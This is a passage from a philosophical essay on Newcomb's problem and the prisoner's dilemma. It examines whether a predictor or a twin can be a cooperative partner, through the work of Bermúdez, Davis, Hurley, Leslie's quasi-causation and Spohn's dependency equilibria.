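Treating the predictor as a player in a game is fairly common. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) counted two players, the chooser and a "wise being", and argued that people who disagree about the boxes have different games in mind. In the one-boxer's game, the being fixes how its forecasts depend on the choice, and the chooser fixes how likely she is to take one box. In the two-boxer's game, the being fixes how likely each forecast is, and the chooser decides independently of it. Wolpert and Benford gave the being strategies but no payoffs. Their analysis can therefore show which act the chooser should take in each game, but not whether both players would prefer some other outcome, which is the subject of Sobel's thesis.

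Bermúdez denied that the predictor is a player. He distinguished parametric choices, in which the environment fixes everything except the agent's own act, from strategic choices, in which what is rational for each player depends partly on what the others choose. In a 2015 reply to Walker, he classed Newcomb's problem as parametric and gave three reasons, which Badici quotes and rejects. One is that the predictor effectively knows what the chooser will do, and no player in a strategic game may know that about another player. Badici answers that a reliable forecast is knowledge only if it is also true, which the rules of the game cannot guarantee.

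Bermúdez also argued that the predictor does not, strictly speaking, choose, because what the chooser does directly determines what the predictor does. Badici replies that the predictor is able to do otherwise, and that the chooser's act does not cause the prediction. This is a good answer if the predictor is a person deciding whether to fill a box, but it is less convincing for the computer in Lewis's discussion. Sobel can accept that a version with such a computer is not a prisoner's dilemma, because he claims only that some versions are.

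Bermúdez's remaining reason, which bears most directly on the 1991 thesis, is that no preference ordering over the outcomes determines what the predictor does. Badici responds that anyone playing "the prediction game" must prefer the two outcomes in which the forecast is true to the two in which it is false. Those are the preferences of the accuracy-only predictor in the table, who is not in a prisoner's dilemma with Ann because Sobel's dilemma requires the predictor to care which true forecast he makes. Badici did not need them to be in one, because he was defending Lewis's claim that two Newcomb problems side by side can form a strategic game. In that game, each prisoner's winnings supply the preferences.

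Bermúdez is right that the standard story does not give the predictor such a preference, but it does not rule one out either. Adding the preference does not change Ann's payoffs or let her influence what is in the box, but it may change what her choice is evidence of. A one-sided predictor who is sure enough of his forecast still has reason to act on it, so the addition can be harmless. A strict predictor who follows his preferences leaves the box empty for everyone. In that case, Bermúdez's doubt about whether he is both a predictor and a player is much harder to answer.

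## Do these results give a reason to cooperate with a twin?

There are two arguments for Ann leaving her thousand when she faces a psychological twin. The evidential argument is that her leaving it is strong evidence that Bob leaves his, so cooperating has the higher news value. The cooperative argument, which Sobel mentioned, is that Ann and Bob should each do their part in joint cooperation because both prefer it to joint defection.

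The evidential argument would also work if Bob were a machine with no interests, so long as his act was tied to Ann's, but the cooperative argument requires a second agent who shares one of her preferences. Sobel's 1985 result therefore bears mainly on the evidential argument, and his 1991 result on the cooperative one.

### Davis's argument from symmetry

A well-known argument suggests that Ann doesn't need a twin, because rationality makes the players enough alike. Anatol Rapoport put it forward in 1966. Lawrence Davis defended a version in 1977 and 1985, arguing, as *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) explains, that under certain conditions it is rational to cooperate even in a single play. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, restates the argument in terms of a "mirror principle". It runs roughly as follows:

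1. People in the same decision situation act in the same way.
2. Ann and Bob are in the same decision situation, because the game is symmetrical.
3. So either both will cooperate or both will defect.
4. Each prefers that both cooperate.
5. So each should cooperate.

Step 3, that Ann and Bob will match, is not enough to reach step 5. For that, Ann needs to think that Bob will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects, which is the condition Sobel required of a near-certainty Newcomb problem.

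Suppose two good students each have to add 17 and 25. Each is nearly sure that their answers will match, because each expects both of them to write 42. But if one of them found herself writing 43, a match would be very unlikely, because she would have no reason to think that the other had made the same mistake. If rationality requires defecting, two rational prisoners are like these students. Ann would be making a mistake if she cooperated, and her mistake would not be evidence that Bob had made it too. If the students shared a faulty calculator, however, even a wrong answer from one would be a good guide to the other's. The argument for cooperating needs this second kind of likeness, which covers errors as well as correct reasoning, and which twins have but two merely rational people may not.

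A defender of Davis could reply that Ann doesn't yet know which act is rational. While the question is open, she can think that Bob will reach the same answer as her, whichever it is, and the match then holds given either act. This fairly describes someone undecided, but it won't persuade anyone who already accepts the dominance argument, since that person thinks the question is settled and that a cooperator has got it wrong. Spohn accepts Davis's conclusion but finds the argument too quick for a similar reason. Mutual defection satisfies the mirror principle just as well as mutual cooperation, and the argument contains no theory of rationality that favours one over the other.

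Critics also object that the conclusion is unstable. Once Ann has decided to cooperate and inferred that Bob will too, she can see that she would gain $1,000 by changing her mind. Defenders answer that Bob would then change his mind as well. That may be true of a very close twin, but only if the two are also alike in how they reconsider their decisions.

### Hurley's collective power

*Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action* (Hurley 1991), published immediately before Sobel's 1991 paper in *Synthese*, gives a different account of the appeal of cooperation. Hurley observed that evidential reasoning applies equally to a range of cases, but its recommendations are much more attractive in some than in others. Suppose a gene causes both a disease and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Lighting a cigarette is then bad news about one's genes, but few people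 think this is a reason not to light it. Many who see no reason to abstain still feel some pull towards cooperating with a twin.

Hurley suggested that cooperative reasoning explains the difference. On this view, cooperation is attractive in a prisoner's dilemma because the players together have causal power over outcomes on which they agree. If both leave their thousand, they cause both to get a million. Nobody shares such a power with a gene. People may be drawn to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because they naturally assume that the chooser and the predictor also have this power together, an assumption Hurley considered unwarranted.

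Hurley's later paper *Rational Agency, Cooperation and Mind-reading* (2005) describes the reasoning in terms of "units of activity". One assesses what a unit does by its consequences, given everything that happens outside the unit. If the unit is Ann alone, Bob's act is outside it, and taking the thousand adds $1,000 whatever he does. If the unit is the pair, Bob's act is part of what the unit does. The pair has four options, and leaving both thousands produces a million each, compared with a thousand each if they take both. This calculation uses only causal consequences, not news values. Hurley argued that the unit need not be an individual for agency to be rational, and that taking part in a collective unit can be rational in a prisoner's dilemma.

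It matters that only the unit changes, and not what Ann wants. With Lewis's sums, her leaving the thousand raises the pair's total winnings by $999,000 whatever Bob does, so if she cared only about the total, she would cooperate without any thought of joint action. But then she would not be in a prisoner's dilemma, because her payoffs would no longer be those in the table. Unselfishness would not always help, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that members of a group who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may all do worse by those goals than if they had not pursued them individually.

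One difficulty is that Ann controls only her own half of the joint act. Mutual cooperation may be the best option for the pair, but Ann can't choose it by herself. If Bob thinks only about his own act, there is no collective unit for her to take part in, and doing her share of the plan gets her nothing. Hurley's phrase "agreed outcomes" is a reminder that people usually join a common effort with some assurance that the others will do their part, and the prisoners can't give each other that assurance.

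If Ann is inclined to ask what "we" should do, and Bob is her twin, she has grounds for thinking that he is asking the same question. A causal decision theorist can accept this inference, because it concerns a matter of fact, namely whether Ann has a partner. Ann then does her part because of the joint plan, not because doing it would be good news. The cooperative argument is therefore separate from the evidential one, but it may still need some of the same evidence.

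### Predictors as partners

Hurley's diagnosis of one-boxing assumes that the chooser and the predictor lack the power that the prisoners have. Sobel's 1991 result complicates this assumption, because some predictors share the chooser's interest in the one-box outcome. With such a predictor, his filling the box and her taking only that box jointly cause a result that both prefer to the equilibrium. But they still have not agreed on anything, and their shared preference does not amount to an agreement.

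Sobel said only that his results "may open" opportunities for cooperative reasoning, which is much weaker than saying that the chooser ought to take one box.

An argument has a foothold in a case if the fact it starts from holds there, whether or not the argument is good. The four cases below show how one of the two arguments can have a foothold without the other.

| Case | Is Ann's act strong evidence of the other's? | Do both prefer the cooperative outcome to the equilibrium? | Which argument has a foothold? |
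|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological twins | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Independent prisoners | No | Yes | Cooperative only |
| Reliable predictor who cares only about accuracy | Yes | No | Evidential only |
| Accuracy-only predictor no better than chance | No | No | Neither |

The independent prisoners still have a common interest, but that is far from a sufficient reason for Ann to cooperate, because she lacks the assurance a twin would give her. If she is 99% sure that Bob will defect, then by cooperating she will most likely give him a million and get nothing.

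In the third case, Ann cannot appeal to what "we" want, because the predictor has no preference between the two outcomes in question.

The one-sided predictor, who hopes that people will take one box, belongs in the first row with the twins if he predicts people's choices well and acts on his predictions. Cooperating is easier for him than for Bob, because filling the box for a likely one-boxer is already in his own interest, and only Ann has to pass up a gain. The strict predictor belongs in the second row if he follows his own preferences, since he then leaves the box empty for everyone.

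These cases suggest testing Hurley's explanation by comparing people's choices with two equally reliable predictors, one who hopes for one-boxing and one who doesn't care. If cooperative reasoning attracts people to one-boxing, they should be more attracted to it when they know that the predictor shares their interest. If they are responding only to the evidence, the predictor's hopes should make no difference.

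### Leslie's quasi-causation

A causal decision theorist such as Lewis would reply to both arguments that Ann has no influence over Bob and that defecting is still her dominant act. Similarity may make her optimistic about him, and a shared preference may make her wish they could act together, but neither changes these facts.

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), John Leslie argued that causal influence is not the only kind of control that matters. He imagined a deterministic universe with two symmetrical halves, in which each person has a double who moves exactly as he does. If Leslie throws a stone and kills a bird, his double throws a stone and kills another. Leslie does not cause the second death, because his double throws the second stone. But he can ensure it, since if he were to throw, his double would too. He called this relation "quasi-causation" and thought it "just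 as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done".

Leslie then replaced the double with a computer replica. A prisoner sits opposite a screen that copies him so well that it looks like a mirror. He tests it by biting his tongue, waving his arms and suddenly shooting a hand towards one of the buttons, and it keeps up with him. The payoffs are Lewis's, with confessing replacing taking the thousand and minutes of freedom replacing dollars. Leslie thought the slight chance that the replica would break down at the last moment was an absurd reason to confess.

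Leslie supported this by comparing the replica with an actor who tries to imitate the prisoner and sometimes fails. Suppose each matches the prisoner's choice 92% of the time, whichever button the prisoner presses. Not confessing then has an expected result of 920,000 minutes, and confessing 81,000. Everyone should accept those figures in the actor's case, because the prisoner's act influences the actor's. A table of the four outcomes would still make confessing look dominant, so Leslie concluded that the dominance argument wrongly treats connected choices as disconnected.

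The comparison shows that dominance reasoning is unsafe when one choice depends on the other, which nobody denies, but not that the replica's kind of dependence matters in the same way as the actor's. For the replica, 920,000 and 81,000 are news values, and confessing still has the higher causal expected value, by 1,000 minutes. Leslie needs a reason to treat the replica like the actor, and he claims that if the prisoner pressed the other button, the replica would too.

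Whether that claim is true depends on what one holds fixed when imagining the different choice. Leslie holds the likeness fixed, whereas a causal theorist holds fixed whatever the prisoner cannot influence, including what the replica is about to do, and so imagines a mismatch. The causal theorist's approach is awkward in the symmetrical universe, because in a deterministic world Leslie could not have acted differently unless the past or the laws of nature had been different, and a change confined to his half would break the symmetry that defines the case. Leslie's position is most persuasive here. It is much weaker with imperfect replicas, because mismatches do occur and nothing guarantees that one replica would choose differently if the other did. Leslie is then left with only a conditional probability, which the evidential theorist already had.

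Leslie restricted quasi-causation in two ways. If two people each swallow twenty aspirins, one hoping for a cure and the other for death, their acts match, but not because of any relevant likeness between them. Leslie counted this as an illusion of quasi-causation, and he would presumably say the same of Sobel's independent prisoners if separate habits lead them to the same act. He also denied that a person who smokes could quasi-cause an identical twin to have the genes for a disease, however well smoking was correlated with those genes. On his view, a person can quasi-cause similar behaviour in someone else but not the factors that produce it.

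This second restriction avoids the unwelcome advice about smoking, but it is hard to justify. Suppose the twins behave alike because they share genes. If Ann had behaved differently and her twin had still matched her, the most natural explanation would be that their genes had been different. Leslie accepts the conclusion about the twin's behaviour but rejects the step about the genes that leads to it. Hurley's account has less difficulty with this contrast, since a twin, unlike a gene, can be a partner in a joint act.

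Leslie thought that even very weak quasi-causation could matter in practice. If confessing alone adds one minute to the million, Lewis's formula gives a threshold of only 0.5000005. Leslie also suggested that a Democrat, by voting, might quasi-cause hundreds of like-minded people to vote. But he conceded that some Republicans resemble the Democrat in their reluctance to get out of bed, and that the Democrat's voting would bring some of them out too. So evidence that others will act as one does doesn't always show that they will act for the same end.

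### Spohn's dependency equilibria

Wolfgang Spohn looked for a theory of rational play that would imply cooperation. In the dilemma he used, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, the players choose independently, and the only Nash equilibrium of this game is mutual defection. In Robert Aumann's correlated equilibria, the players' acts can depend on a common signal, but a player who considers departing from her part still assumes that this would not change the other's act. Mutual defection is again the only equilibrium.

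Spohn's "dependency equilibrium" drops that assumption and allows any dependence between the players' acts. It is a joint probability distribution over those acts in which every act a player might perform has the highest news value available to that player. In one family of equilibria for this dilemma, each player cooperates with probability *x* and has an expected payoff of 1 + *x*. If a player cooperates, the chance that the other cooperates is (1 + *x*)/2, and if she defects, it is *x*/2. The news value of cooperating is therefore 2 × (1 + *x*)/2, and that of defecting is 3 × *x*/2 + 1 × (1 − *x*/2), both of which equal 1 + *x*. Throughout this family, Lewis's average reliability is exactly 0.75, which is his threshold when the small prize is worth half the large one. This is expected because a player who might do either act must find their news values equal.

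At the top of the family of dependency equilibria, both players are certain to cooperate, and each gets 2. Mutual defection, at the bottom, is also a dependency equilibrium, so the concept permits cooperation without requiring it. Spohn argues for choosing the top one because no other dependency equilibrium is better for either player.

Certain cooperation raises a technical problem that leads back to Sobel. If Ann has no chance of defecting, there is no ordinary conditional probability of what Bob does given that she defects. Spohn therefore approaches certainty through a sequence of distributions in which every outcome has some probability. Here are two distributions close to certain cooperation:

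| | Dependent choices | Independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that both cooperate | 0.9898 | 0.9801 |
| Probability that both defect | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of each mismatch | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| News value of cooperating | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| News value of defecting | 1.02 | 2.98 |

Both columns can be adjusted to bring cooperation closer to certainty, but cooperating has the higher news value only in the first. Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exist. It therefore shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium for players whose choices depend on each other, but not whether Ann and Bob are such players. As in Sobel's 1985 argument, that depends on what Ann believes about the act she is almost sure not to perform.

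Spohn acknowledged that his equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense", because Ann's choice appears to depend on Bob's and Bob's on hers. He answered that a correlation can come from a common cause rather than a causal loop. He proposed that the players' decision situations, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions from which they act, have such a cause. The players can maintain this "entanglement" and cooperate, or break it and defect.

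This removes the loop but does not yet answer the causal theorist, because if Ann can break the entanglement without affecting Bob, she gains by breaking it. Spohn hoped to answer this objection with "reflexive" decision models, which represent the agent's own decision situation as one of the causes at work and so allow for a theory of commitment. He only sketched this defence in the paper, and it faces a difficulty whether or not Ann can now shape a common cause of both acts. If she can, she has some influence over Bob, and the choice no longer meets Lewis's condition that nothing she does affects whether she gets her million. If she cannot, her cooperating is only a sign that the common cause was favourable.
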